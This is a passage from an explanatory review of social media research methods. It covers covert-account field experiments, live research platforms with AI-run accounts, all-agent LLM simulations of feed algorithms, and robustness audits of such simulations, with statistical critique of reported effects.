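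The study took place in August and September 2024, with each of its three conditions in a separate week. In the control week, participants talked among themselves. In each of the other two weeks, the researchers secretly ran six accounts that published 100 prewritten posts, all left-wing in one week and all right-wing in the other. The accounts didn't insult anyone or answer replies, and their posts made up less than 5% of the total. The topics were transgender rights, climate change, AI, and Israel and Palestine.

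Alister and colleagues recruited 160 Americans for each week, and the three groups were similar in politics and demographics. Participants answered a survey on Monday, used the platform from Tuesday to Thursday, and answered another survey on Friday. In all, 311 people finished: 93 in the control week, 102 in the left-wing week and 116 in the right-wing week. The table gives the differences from the control week, adjusted for people's Monday answers, with standard errors in brackets.

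| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Left-wing accounts | Right-wing accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Political beliefs, averaged over 48 questions (higher is more right-wing) | +0.14 (0.50) | +1.32 (0.49) |
| How far Americans agree with each other | −4.30 (2.25) | −4.61 (2.21) |
| Own position relative to other Americans (higher is more right-wing) | −0.22 (1.06) | −2.17 (1.04) |

At the 5% level, all three differences are significant for the right-wing accounts and none are for the left-wing ones. Alister and colleagues conclude that right-wing accounts had small effects on beliefs and on perceptions of the country, but they call the study a preliminary step. One good reason for caution is that they calculated the standard errors as if the 311 people were independent. Everyone in a given week read the same feed, so the experiment has three independent communities, one in each condition.

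Two weeks without any secret accounts would also have differed somewhat. One might have included a persuasive conservative who posted constantly, or news that changed the conversation (Alister and colleagues noticed no major political event). If τ is the standard deviation of such differences between communities, the standard error of the 1.32-point effect becomes

√(0.49² + 2τ²)

The effect stops being significant at the 5% level once τ reaches about 0.33, a third of a point on a 100-point scale. This corresponds to an intraclass correlation of less than 0.01 in the design effect. We can't tell from these data whether τ is above or below 0.33, because each condition ran only once. The beliefs of participants in the control and left-wing weeks ended up only 0.14 points apart, which is mildly reassuring, but this is a single comparison with a standard error of 0.50.

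The results on agreement are especially hard to interpret. The two campaigns differ from the control week by almost the same amount, so their p-values (0.038 for the right-wing campaign and 0.057 for the other) don't show that only the right-wing one mattered. Both campaigns may have made the country seem more divided, or the control week may have been unusually friendly. With only one control community, the results fit either explanation.

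Dropout makes the result somewhat less certain. The completion rate was 58% in the control week, 64% in the left-wing week and 73% in the right-wing week. Most of the dropouts, 127 of the 480 recruits, never responded to the first invitation, but later departures could still matter. In the right-wing week, a noticeable number of left-leaning participants disliked the platform. If, hypothetically, only ten more had moved ten points further left in irritation and then quit, including them would have reduced the 1.32-point effect to about 0.4.

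Alister and colleagues' observations within each week are still informative. Posts from the secret accounts received 43% more engagement than participants' posts on average, but about as much as participants' own political posts. This suggests that people responded to these posts because they took a side, not because of anything peculiar to the secret accounts. GPT-4 sorted posts by political stance and agreed with human coders 71% of the time. Total activity was higher in both campaign weeks than in the control week, but 25% more people finished the right-wing week than the control week, which may explain part of that week's increase.

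A *randomisation test* shows how many communities such a study needs. It compares the observed difference between conditions with the differences under every other possible assignment of communities to conditions. With one community per condition, the only other assignment swaps the two and gives a difference of the same size in the opposite direction, so no result can count as unusual. With three communities per condition, there are 20 possible assignments, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. With four, there are 70, and the smallest p-value is about 0.03. The Reddit experiment, with six communities in total, could not have reached 0.05 on this test.

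The researchers could have split Magpie's participants among twelve servers of about 26 people, with four servers per condition, and run them all in the same week. At the same posting rate, each server would still have collected roughly 500 posts in three days, which is plenty to read. The researchers would have had to cut the secret posts to about 25 per server to keep their share the same. Smaller communities might develop differently, but comparing conditions with four servers each would be much more informative than comparing single weeks.

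Short tasks allow far more groups. For a study of gender and leadership on Deliberate Lab, psychologists divided 1,000 people into 250 groups of four, each with two men. Members discussed a survival problem, elected a leader and were paid according to the leader's performance. They could see each other's gender in half the groups and appeared as anonymous animals in the other half. With 125 groups in each condition, a few unusual groups have little effect on the overall results. However, such short tasks don't give members time to build a reputation, as they could over several days.

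### What the newer platforms let researchers do

Software is making such experiments quicker to build. The election study needed no custom code in Deliberate Lab, and one of the psychologists told Qian and colleagues that building it elsewhere would have taken at least two to three months. In the platform's first twelve months of public access, researchers created 597 experiments and 9,195 participants entered. The number of experiments overstates completed research, because 74% of those from the last six months had no participants, and many of these were probably tests.

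VIRENA is closer to ordinary social media. It copies the interfaces of Instagram, Facebook, Reddit, X, WhatsApp and Messenger, and several people can use a copy together. Researchers can also vary moderation between conditions. They choose how the software detects a violation (keywords, text patterns or a language model's judgement), whether it flags the post, deletes it or shows a warning, and how long it waits before acting. For example, the software could delete insults immediately in one condition and warn the writer a minute later in another. It records when each participant saw each post, so researchers can check whether anyone saw an insult before it was deleted.

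TWON, short for TWin of Online Social Networks, is a research platform from an EU project. *TWON social media* (2026) lists four uses: a disinformation study with 272 participants, a science communication study with 1,200, a study of toxic comments with 574, and simulations with 54 agents. According to E3-JSI's *TWON RKI case study application*, the science communication study took place in March 2025 with Germany's public health institute and randomly assigned people to different messages about vaccines.

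A feature that exists in the software may not have appeared in any study with people:

| Feature | Where it exists | Reported use with people |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of particular services | VIRENA | No study described by Hoes and colleagues |
| Live groups | VIRENA, Deliberate Lab | 250 groups in the Deliberate Lab election study |
| AI participants alongside people | VIRENA, TWON, Deliberate Lab | A first TWON study in 2024, without results in the project's report |
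| Intervention in hostile comments | VIRENA, TWON | AI rewriting of comments on TWON, 574 people |
| Adjustable ranking of posts | TWON; planned for VIRENA | None; TWON compared rankings among 54 agents |

VIRENA can currently show posts in a fixed or random order. Ranking by engagement or personal interest is planned but not available, so the platform does not yet suit researchers who want to test these kinds of ranking on groups of people.

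Even a completed study may support less than its description suggests. In the TWON study of toxic comments, participants saw one post at a time and wrote a comment, and a language model offered a politer version that they could accept or reject. E3-JSI's *Toxicity Prevention Study Platform* reports that the rewritten comments were significantly less toxic than the originals, which mostly confirms that the model followed its instructions. It also reports that later discussion improved when people accepted the rewrite. But people who accept are probably calmer to begin with, and may be commenting in calmer discussions. To measure the effect on later discussion, researchers would have to offer rewrites in a random selection of discussions and compare these with the rest, including discussions where nobody accepted a rewrite.

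### Adding AI-run accounts to real groups

In a mixed group, real people talk with each other and with accounts that researchers control. For example, researchers might add two AI-run accounts to each group of eight people. In a randomly chosen half of the groups, the accounts are instructed to ask people to explain their views, and in the other half to chat about the topic. The difference in how the human members behave estimates the total effect of the instructions on groups of this kind, including how people respond to the accounts and how they then affect each other.

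Both conditions need the same number of accounts. Otherwise, the effect of the instructions can't be separated from the effect of having more accounts. Magpie had this problem with its secret accounts, although they were scripted. The control week had none, so the 1.32-point effect combines the effect of right-wing content with that of 100 extra political posts. The right-wing and left-wing weeks are better matched in this respect, and their results differ by about 1.2 points, but the comparison still has only one community per condition.

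Researchers randomise the instructions given to an account, not its individual messages. An account told to ask for explanations will write different things in an angry group than in a friendly one. Replies aren't randomised either, so comparing people who replied to the account with people who ignored it doesn't show the effect of talking to it, because talkative and curious people are more likely to reply.

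Controlling who can see the accounts gives a better estimate of how their influence spreads. Suppose the platform hides the accounts from four randomly chosen people in every group, and the average number of hostile posts per person is as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Accounts ask for explanations | Accounts just chat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can see the accounts | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
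| People who cannot | 3.6 | 4.0 | −0.4 |

The people who can't see the accounts wrote 0.4 fewer hostile posts because the other members behaved differently towards them. A platform with a single participant could not measure this spillover. The −1.0 is the effect on people who can see the accounts when half the group can, and it might be larger if everyone could. One drawback of the design is that people will see replies to messages hidden from them. Hiding those replies too would make the conversation more natural but remove part of the spillover.

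An AI-run account can also influence a group by talking a lot. On Deliberate Lab, such accounts at first answered nearly every message, and faster models came to dominate the conversation. Qian and colleagues had the model decide each time whether to respond, and added a typing speed in words per minute. They also had to tell the accounts to ignore their pseudonyms, because one called "Anonymous Bear" was liable to make puns. If one set of instructions leads to longer or more frequent messages, people may be reacting to the volume. Researchers should measure message length and frequency, and set the same limits on them in every condition.

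According to CORDIS's *TWin of Online Social Networks*, TWON's first study had mixed groups, like *AI-human hybrid conversations*, with people and bots using the same site. In the forum experiment in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, by contrast, AI only helped people to write, so every comment came from a human member.

In a group that mixes real participants with AI-run accounts, one clumsy AI-run account may lead people to doubt the real members too, and to ignore or insult them as if they were machines. This cannot happen on Spark Social, where all the other users are bots. VIRENA lets researchers make an account sound like a typical user or openly artificial, but this setting changes the account's language as well as how artificial it seems. Researchers can avoid that problem by randomising only whether AI-run accounts are labelled, as on a single-participant platform. In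 a mixed group, this would also show whether the labels change how people treat each other.

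## Building a platform populated only by AI agents

Human participants bring their own identities, memories and daily routines to a research platform. In an all-agent simulation, researchers have to write these into the software, along with rules for who follows whom and what each feed shows. Any of these choices can affect the result.

Two reusable frameworks supply most of the components needed to build an agent-only platform. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) can imitate either X or Reddit, and *Y Social* (Rossetti, Stella and colleagues, 2024) is modelled on services such as X, Mastodon and Bluesky.

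### The parts of a simulation

The persona is usually a short description at the start of every prompt. In Y Social, it gives the agent's age, political leaning, interests and education, and a high or low value for each of five personality traits. OASIS can use the profiles and past posts of real users, or generate new users. The generated users can be unrealistic because the software draws traits such as age and profession independently, so a 19-year-old is as likely to be a surgeon as a 50-year-old is. Personas based on survey respondents avoid this problem because each combination of traits belongs to a real person.

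An agent needs memory to react to anything outside its current prompt. OASIS stores the posts an agent has seen, its actions and the reasons it gave for them. The agents in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* ran on Y Social and had no memory of their own. The software included up to three earlier messages from a thread in each prompt, so an agent could follow a conversation but could not recognise an agent it had argued with the previous week.

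The action menu lists what an agent may do. OASIS offers 21 actions, including muting, searching and doing nothing. Many simulations also fix an action budget, the number of actions an agent may take at each step, which can hide the effect researchers are looking for. If every agent takes exactly two actions per step, a more interesting feed cannot raise the total. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) therefore varies the budget as part of the experiment, and warns that a cruder analysis might conclude that recommendation has no effect on engagement.

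The network records who follows whom. Researchers can fix it at the start or let agents follow and unfollow each other during the simulation. If researchers build a fixed network in which users mostly encounter people who agree with them, they cannot count the resulting echo chamber as a finding.

The feed rule selects the posts an agent receives. Y Social offers five rules: random posts, newest first, most popular, and two versions that favour accounts the agent follows. When OASIS imitates X, it mixes popular posts from followed accounts with strangers' posts that match the agent's interests. For Reddit, it uses a formula that Reddit has disclosed:

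score = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) × (t − t₀)/45,000

Here u and d are the numbers of upvotes and downvotes, and t − t₀ is the number of seconds between a fixed date in 2005 and the post's submission. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times the net upvotes to rank level with one submitted 12.5 hours later. It needs only about 45% more net upvotes to rank level with one submitted two simulated hours later, so votes largely determine the order in a short run.

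The formula also ranks disliked posts far below posts without votes. By late 2024, the time term exceeded 13,000, so a post with a single downvote scored below −13,000 while a post without votes scored 0. This may matter for an experiment in which Yang and colleagues gave some comments an initial like or dislike. Disliked comments received much lower final scores from agents than from people, and they conclude that agents are more prone to herd behaviour. But if the feed ranked those comments by this formula, one dislike would have pushed a comment below every comment without votes. Fewer agents would have seen it, and its low final score would partly reflect the ranking.

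The clock determines which agents act and when. One step in OASIS normally represents three minutes, and each agent has a separate probability of being active in each hour of the day. Simpler simulations pick one agent at random for each step, so it is unclear whether a run represents a week or a year.

Most outcome measures come directly from the database, such as the number of followers each agent has. Researchers can also score the text automatically or question the agents. Yang and colleagues asked their agents for advice on a dilemma at every tenth step and had another language model judge whether the answers had become more extreme.

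### One agent's turn

Suppose Y Social activates an agent whose persona is a 34-year-old conservative with an interest in cars. If the agent reads a post, its turn goes as follows:

1. The client, the program that runs the agents, sends the persona and a list of possible actions to the language model.
2. The model returns one word, such as "read".
3. The client asks the server, which stores all the posts and follows, for something to read. The server applies the agent's feed rule and returns a shortlist.
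4. The client picks one post from the shortlist at random.
5. The model receives the persona again with the text of that post, and answers that it likes the post, dislikes it or is neutral.
6. The server records the reaction, which can change how high the post ranks for other agents.
7. Depending on the reaction, the client may ask the model whether to follow or unfollow the author.

The client picks from the shortlist at random, so the order of the posts within it has no effect, unlike the order of a feed that people scroll through. Ranking experiments in Y Social therefore test only the effect of which posts make the shortlist.

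In the second step, the prompt tells the model to "select a word randomly" from the list, although Rossetti and colleagues describe their agents as free to choose what to do. The persona therefore probably has little influence on whether an agent posts or reads. Language models also tend to favour some words when asked to choose at random, so the balance between posting and reading may be an artefact of that bias.

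### Scale and reuse

The largest OASIS simulation had a million ordinary agents and 196 with many followers. It ran for 60 steps, or three simulated hours, and took up to a week on 24 data-centre processors. Each ordinary agent had a 1% chance of being active at each step, so about 55% of them (0.99⁶⁰) were probably never active.

A simulation of this size is impractical to repeat many times, since comparing two feed rules with ten runs each could occupy the same hardware for 20 weeks. For most causal questions, many runs with a few hundred agents are a better use of the money.

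Other researchers have adapted both frameworks. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) builds on OASIS to imitate the Chinese service Weibo and test how signs of popularity affect agents. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) uses Y Social with the language model switched off. All 1,000 agents share the same fixed action probabilities, so systematic differences in their visibility must come from the feed rule and the network.

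### An early test of feed algorithms

*Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues, 2023) compared three feeds in one of the first experiments of this kind. Its coauthors include Chris Bail, one of the researchers behind Spark Social. The team based 500 agents on Twitter users who had answered the 2020 American National Election Study, a large survey of US political attitudes. The agents shared news stories from 1 July 2020, then liked and commented on each other's posts, with GPT-3.5 writing their text.

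The outcomes were toxicity, as scored by Perspective API, and the *E–I index*, which measures how far interaction crosses group lines:

E–I index = (E − I) / (E + I)

E is the number of interactions between members of different groups (external), and I is the number within groups (internal). The index runs from −1, when all interaction is internal, to 1, when all of it is external. If 8 out of 100 comments cross party lines, the index is (8 − 92)/100 = −0.84. A value of 0 means an even split. Random mixing would give 0 with two groups of equal size and about 0.33 with three.

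| Feed | Toxicity | E–I index, comments | Share of comments across parties | E–I index, likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular posts from followed accounts | 0.09 | −0.89 | 5.5% | −0.97 |
| Popular posts from everyone | 0.13 | −0.70 | 15% | −0.78 |
| Posts that the author's opponents liked | 0.07 | 0.33 | 66.5% | −0.18 |

The third feed uses a *bridging algorithm*, which promotes content that appeals to people on both sides. In the simulation it produced the most conversation between parties and the least toxicity, whereas showing everyone's popular posts increased both conversation between parties and toxicity.

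Some of these results follow from how the researchers set up the simulation. Each agent followed 30 others, mostly with similar politics, so the isolation in the first feed is largely an assumption. The bridging feed promotes posts already liked by the other party, so a rise in such likes is partly built in. The researchers told agents to comment by replying to a message that their persona was "likely to react to emotionally", and allowed swearing and personal attacks. This may be a reasonable correction for a model that is otherwise too polite, but it weakens the evidence that popular feeds provoke anger by themselves. Törnberg and colleagues report one value per feed, with no measure of variation between runs. The design supports about as much as they claim, which is that the results are possible outcomes to guide further research.

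### Six changes to a simulated platform

The 2023 experiment used a fixed network, but Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, let the network develop during the run. They again used 500 personas from the American National Election Study, this time with GPT-4o-mini. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen agent could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow another user, so each agent had about 20 turns. The agent's timeline showed five posts from accounts it followed and five that the software chose from highly reposted content by strangers.

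They ran this baseline five times and found three familiar problems. The average E–I index for follows was −0.84, so about 92% of follows stayed within a party. More partisan users had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11) and more reposts (0.09). Attention was also very unequal, which they measured with the *Gini coefficient*:

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

For followers, xᵢ is user i's follower count, n is the number of users and x̄ is the mean follower count. The formula averages the difference in follower count over every pair of users, then divides by twice the mean. If four users have two followers each, the Gini coefficient is 0. If one of them has all eight followers, it is 0.75, and this maximum approaches 1 as the number of users grows.

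The baseline Gini coefficients were 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. The repost figure is high partly because there were only about 1.1 reposts per post. Even if agents had distributed reposts completely at random, many posts would have received none, and the coefficient would have been about 0.50. For followers, who averaged 6.9 per user, a random distribution would have given 0.21.

Larooij and Törnberg then tested six interventions, running each five times. The two middle columns show the most followers any user had and the most reposts any post received, averaged over the five runs.

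| Condition | Change | Top user's followers | Top post's reposts | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 203 | 243 | |
| Chronological | Strangers' posts appear newest first | 56 | 57 | Much less inequality; stronger link between extremity and influence |
| Downplay dominant | Favours strangers' posts with few reposts | 132 | 121 | Somewhat less inequality |
| Boost out-partisan | Favours strangers with opposing politics | 188 | 181 | Little change |
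| Bridging attributes | Favours posts that score highly for empathy and reasoning | 168 | 180 | E–I index of −0.74; weaker link between extremity and influence; slightly more inequality |
| Hide social statistics | Hides follower and repost counts | 190 | 169 | More follows and reposts; little structural change |
| Hide biography | Hides biographies when agents decide whom to follow | 192 | 200 | Little change |

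Chronological order had the largest effect. The Gini coefficients fell to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts, in each case removing about half of the inequality above the random level. Popularity no longer brought posts extra exposure, so early luck mattered less.

The side effect is harder to interpret. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the feed no longer selects for popularity. The correlation between partisanship and followers could also rise simply because follower counts vary less. Suppose differences in partisanship account for a standard deviation of 2 followers. If the total standard deviation is 18, the correlation is 2/18, or 0.11. If chronological order halves the total to 9 by preventing a few users from gaining very large followings, the correlation rises to 0.22, although extreme users have gained no followers. Comparing the average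 follower counts of strongly and weakly partisan users in each condition would show which explanation is right.

Larooij and Törnberg describe their interventions as upper bounds on real-world effects, because no company would apply them so strictly, but this is doubtful. The four changes to the feed affected only the five posts from strangers, and a rule that reordered the whole timeline might do more. The simulation also leaves out one of the main reasons companies resist such changes, which is that users may lose interest in a dull feed and leave. The agents could not do this, since posts and reposts together account for about 100% of the recorded actions in every condition. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that their model does not capture the user experience.

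### What five runs can show

The individual baseline runs show how much the results vary by chance. Each interval below is the mean plus or minus 2.78 standard errors, which gives a 95% interval for five runs.

| Baseline measure | Five runs | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E–I index | −0.74, −0.86, −0.85, −0.89, −0.84 | −0.84 | 0.057 | −0.91 to −0.77 |
| Partisanship and followers, correlation | 0.01, 0.12, 0.14, 0.14, 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.057 | 0.04 to 0.18 |
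| Partisanship and reposts, correlation | 0.03, 0.11, 0.10, 0.12, 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.036 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| Gini, followers | 0.83, 0.83, 0.82, 0.82, 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.008 | 0.82 to 0.84 |
| Gini, reposts | 0.94, 0.94, 0.94, 0.93, 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.007 | 0.93 to 0.95 |

Chronological order clearly reduces inequality in follower counts. The Gini coefficient for followers falls from 0.83 to 0.51, a drop almost 40 times its standard deviation across baseline runs.

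The effect of bridging on segregation is much less certain. The first baseline run had an E–I index of −0.74, the same as the average with the bridging algorithm, so chance alone moved one run as far from the baseline average as bridging did on average. The standard error of the baseline mean is 0.057/√5, or about 0.025. If the bridging runs varied as much, the difference of 0.10 has a standard error of √(0.025² + 0.025²), or about 0.036, and a 95% interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.18. On its own, this difference would just reach statistical significance. But Larooij and Törnberg tested six interventions, and if none of them affected segregation, the chance that at least one would reach the 5% level is about 26%.

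Five runs also do not show that the other interventions left segregation unchanged. With this much variation, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a change in the E–I index only if the change is about 0.12 or larger. Detecting a change of 0.05 as reliably would take a little over 20 runs per condition, or about 150 runs for the baseline and six interventions. At several hours per run, this would take a lot of computing time, but it is feasible, particularly since runs can take place at the same time.

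### Testing the claim about recommendation algorithms

The baseline platform used a recommendation algorithm based on engagement, though a much simpler one than commercial platforms use: half of each timeline consisted of highly reposted posts by strangers. Larooij and Törnberg nevertheless conclude that the three problems can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization". This claim attracts attention because it implies that changing the algorithm won't fix social media. Elsewhere in the paper, they say more cautiously that the platform lacks complex algorithms.

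The study's own chronological condition is a better test of the claim, and its results differ by problem. The claim is mostly wrong for inequality, because the algorithm accounted for about half of the excess over random. It holds up better for segregation, which chronological order did not reduce. The link between extremity and influence also remained. But every timeline included five posts from strangers, so no condition shows what happens when agents see only the accounts they follow.

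*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) included a baseline without recommendation. In the study, 100 agents discussed remote work for 200 steps, and in the baseline each post went only to its author's direct connections. In two other conditions, the software showed each post to four additional agents. In another two, it added permanent connections between agents before the discussion began. Within each pair, one condition chose the agents by shared connections alone, and the other by closeness in the network combined with similar opinions.

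Agents' opinions ranged from −1 to 1, and the outcome was the variance of those opinions at the end. Without recommendation, opinions stayed divided, with an average variance of 0.64. Recommendation made the division somewhat worse, raising the variance by between 0.05 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.10) and 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) over ten runs with matched networks and agents.

Part of the increase came from extra exposures. An agent had five connections on average, so showing its posts to four more agents increased their audience by about 80%. When Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues stopped each recommendation run after the same number of exposures as in its baseline, the increases shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. People on a live platform have limited time, so a recommended post usually replaces another, and the smaller figures are probably more relevant.

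The results also depend on how the language models respond to opposing views. In separate tests with three models, an agent that received a message from the opposing side moved further towards its own side in 27% to 40% of cases, so more contact between such agents can easily increase division. If people react this way less often, the same recommendations would divide them less.

### Sufficient causes and necessary causes

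A cause is *sufficient* if it produces the outcome under the stated conditions, and *necessary* if the outcome cannot occur without it. Larooij and Törnberg showed that their rules, personas and language model are together sufficient for segregated networks in their simulation. They repeated the baseline with two other language models and found the same broad patterns, which makes a quirk of GPT-4o-mini a less likely explanation. (Whether such results survive changes to arbitrary settings, such as the length of an agent's memory, is the subject of the robustness audits that Ye and colleagues propose.)

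A simulation can help rebut a claim that something is impossible. If someone argued that echo chambers can only arise from engagement ranking, a simulation that produced them under chronological order would show that the argument needs another premise about how people differ from the agents. But it would not show that the same process operates on X, because other processes can produce the same pattern. *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026) describes a model without language models, in which agents adjust numerical opinions by a fixed rule and a feed that recommends posts with similar opinions is enough to create echo chambers. If we see an echo chamber on X, we cannot tell from that alone which of the two processes produced it, or whether a third did.

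The simpler model has the advantage that its equations show every assumption. Language model agents can react to wording, which such equations usually ignore. When Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues added a dismissive sentence to a message without changing its position, agents who disagreed with the sender moved towards the sender's opinion by an average of 0.06, down from 0.23. That sensitivity is useful for studying tone, but fixed probabilities may be enough for studying how attention becomes concentrated.

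Larooij and Törnberg propose that agents repost what provokes them, reposts introduce users to new accounts, and the resulting follows determine what they see next. They call their findings a starting point for further research, and in their 2026 review of the field, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, they return to the difficulty of grounding such models in evidence. The mechanism is uncertain even inside the simulation, because none of the six interventions switched it off. Researchers could switch it off by hiding the original author's name on every repost, so that reposts could no longer lead to follows. If the E–I index stayed near −0.84, the loop would not be necessary for segregation even among these agents.

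## Testing whether an all-agent result depends on arbitrary settings

Larooij and Törnberg gave every agent a timeline of ten posts and wrote the personas in one particular format. Another team could reasonably have shown fifteen posts, or put the same personal details in a table. If the simulated platform became segregated only under the original choices, the segregation would be an artefact of those choices. Rerunning the simulation with new seeds cannot detect this, because every run uses the same timeline length and persona format.

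To test whether a result depends on arbitrary settings, researchers change those settings and check whether the conclusion still holds. Ye and colleagues call this a robustness audit. In a May 2026 paper, they argue that a claim based on an all-agent simulation should be no stronger than its robustness audit supports. They support this argument with two sets of experiments, one on a simple game and one on a simulated social network.

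### How a small difference grows

The game is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

An invented example shows how interaction can enlarge a small difference. Suppose an agent with its persona in a paragraph defects without provocation in 1% of rounds, and an agent with a bullet list does so in 10%. Against an opponent that always cooperates, they cooperate in 99% and 90% of rounds, a gap of 9 percentage points. Now let each agent play a copy of itself, and suppose that both players defect for the rest of the game after the first defection. If c is the chance that an agent cooperates in a round with no earlier defection, the average cooperation rate over ten rounds is

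(c + c³ + c⁵ + … + c¹⁹) / 10

This gives 91% with the paragraph and 42% with the list, so the gap has grown to 49 points. Something similar could happen on a simulated platform if one hostile reply provokes several more.

### Persona format in the game

Ye and colleagues gave agents a persona that told them to maximise their long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit in their opponent's behaviour. They wrote the persona as a paragraph, a bullet list and a table, and ran 30 ten-round games between identical agents with each format. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the bullet list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2. A team that tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the choice between a paragraph and a list hardly matters.

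In October, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, reported almost the same gaps, along with figures for the table format:

| Model | Bullet list compared with paragraph | Table compared with paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 points | −14.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 points | −36.0 points |
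| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 points | −7.7 points |

The list and the table contain almost the same phrases, including "Stay strategic and competitive", yet GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 23% of rounds with the list and 97% with the table. Small differences in wording are unlikely to explain this gap. Some formats may have produced more garbled answers, which would make agents look less cooperative because the software recorded a defection whenever it could not read an answer after one retry. Researchers should count these failures separately for each format.

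Ye and colleagues also had single agents play against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move. For GPT-5.2, switching from the paragraph to the list changed cooperation by 27 points on average against these strategies, compared with 75 points between two agents. Switching from the paragraph to the table changed it by 59 points against the fixed strategies but only 1 point between two agents. Testing agents one at a time is therefore a poor guide to how sensitive a whole simulation will be to such changes.

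Interaction may not explain all of this, because the prompts also differed. In the two-agent games, each prompt described the opponent as another model-driven player "with the same prompt framing". An agent might cooperate more with an apparent copy of itself, whatever the copy does. Comparing first-round choices would help separate the explanations, because neither player has seen a move yet and any difference must come from the prompts.

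### Settings on a simulated social network

In the other experiment, 100 agents discussed whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. Each agent saw recent posts only from its direct connections. In each of 15 rounds, the software activated some of the agents, which could post, repost, reply or stay silent. The agents' opinions never changed, so the experiment measured who interacted with whom, not whether they became more extreme.

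The main outcome was *stance assortativity*, which compares the share of reposts and replies within opinion groups with the share expected from random mixing:

assortativity = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

For example, if 54% of interactions stay within a group and random mixing would give 39%, assortativity is (0.54 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or about 0.25. A value of 0 means agents interact as if opinion made no difference.

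Ye and colleagues varied homophily, the tendency of connected agents to share an opinion at the start. Average assortativity at the end was 0.142 in the low-homophily network, 0.247 in the medium and 0.287 in the high. In the low-homophily network, 46% of interactions stayed within a group, compared with 54% in the other two.

They also changed which side held the best-connected positions, or hubs. This made no significant difference to assortativity, but 76% of interactions stayed within a group when supporters of regulation held the hubs, compared with 69% when opponents did. Both figures are far above the 54% in the homophily experiment's medium network, although all the hub networks also had medium homophily. One possible reason is that the agents' connections came from a fixed list. If all 30 runs in a condition shared one network, they would show how much results vary on that network,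 but not between networks with the same homophily.

The remaining settings are a good argument for repeating audits. The table shows how each one changed assortativity with GPT-5.2.

| Change | May paper | October paper |
|---|---|---|
| Feed of up to 10 posts instead of 5 | +0.030 (from 0.247 to 0.277) | +0.001, not significant |
| Chance of being active in a round of 0.5 instead of 0.3 | No significant change | +0.068 |
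| Memory of 4 rounds instead of 2 | No significant change | −0.009, not significant |
| Personas in prose instead of a bullet list | Not tested | −0.194 |

Of the first three settings, only feed size had a significant effect in May. In October, it had almost no effect with the same model, and the 95% interval of −0.018 to 0.021 excludes the May estimate. Instead, the chance of being active mattered in all four models. The October comparisons matched runs by seed, which can make small effects easier to detect but does not explain why the effect of feed size disappeared.

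Changing the persona format shifted assortativity by 0.194, while moving from low to high homophily shifted it by 0.145. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action across formats in 99.7% of matched decisions, so the format mostly affected whom they replied to or reposted. Prose personas lowered the share of interactions within groups by 5.1 percentage points with GPT-5.2 but raised it by 7.2 points with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

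### Which settings should matter

Ye and colleagues call a setting *context-relevant* if it has a meaningful counterpart in human behaviour or social theory. Homophily is an example, and it ought to affect a simulated echo chamber because people on live platforms also differ in how many like-minded accounts they follow. The punctuation in a persona's description is irrelevant and ought to have no effect. If a result changes with a relevant setting, researchers learn where the result holds, but if it changes substantially with an irrelevant one, it depends on how the simulation was implemented.

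TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations) lists settings that researchers might vary. Eight kinds are design settings, such as the model, memory and network, which change the simulated system. Another five are representation settings, such as format, wording and the order of instructions, which change only how the prompt presents that system. Representation settings can still matter. When the instructions described defection as exploiting the other person, GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 19 percentage points more often, and people might respond to such language too.

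Researchers can disagree about which settings are irrelevant to a claim. Ye and colleagues treat the chance of being active as irrelevant to their echo-chamber claim, but people do differ in how often they use a platform. This classification affects the test's verdict, so researchers should decide on it before they see any results.

Their *Social Simulation Audit Card* has five steps. For Larooij and Törnberg's finding about chronological order, the card might look like this:

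1. State the claim and what has to survive. On this simulated platform, showing strangers' posts newest first reduces inequality in follower counts, and the Gini coefficient must fall by at least 0.10. (The original drop was 0.32.)
2. Classify the settings. The balance of parties and how often agents act are relevant, while persona format and the order of options in the action menu are not.
3. Register the alternatives, models and number of runs before starting.
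4. Report the drop in the Gini coefficient under every alternative, with its uncertainty.
5. Give a verdict. The claim is *robust* if the drop stays above 0.10 throughout, *scope-limited* if it does so only under some of the relevant conditions, and *implementation-sensitive* if an irrelevant choice such as persona format removes it. It is *inconclusive* if the audit covers too few settings or the estimates are too imprecise.

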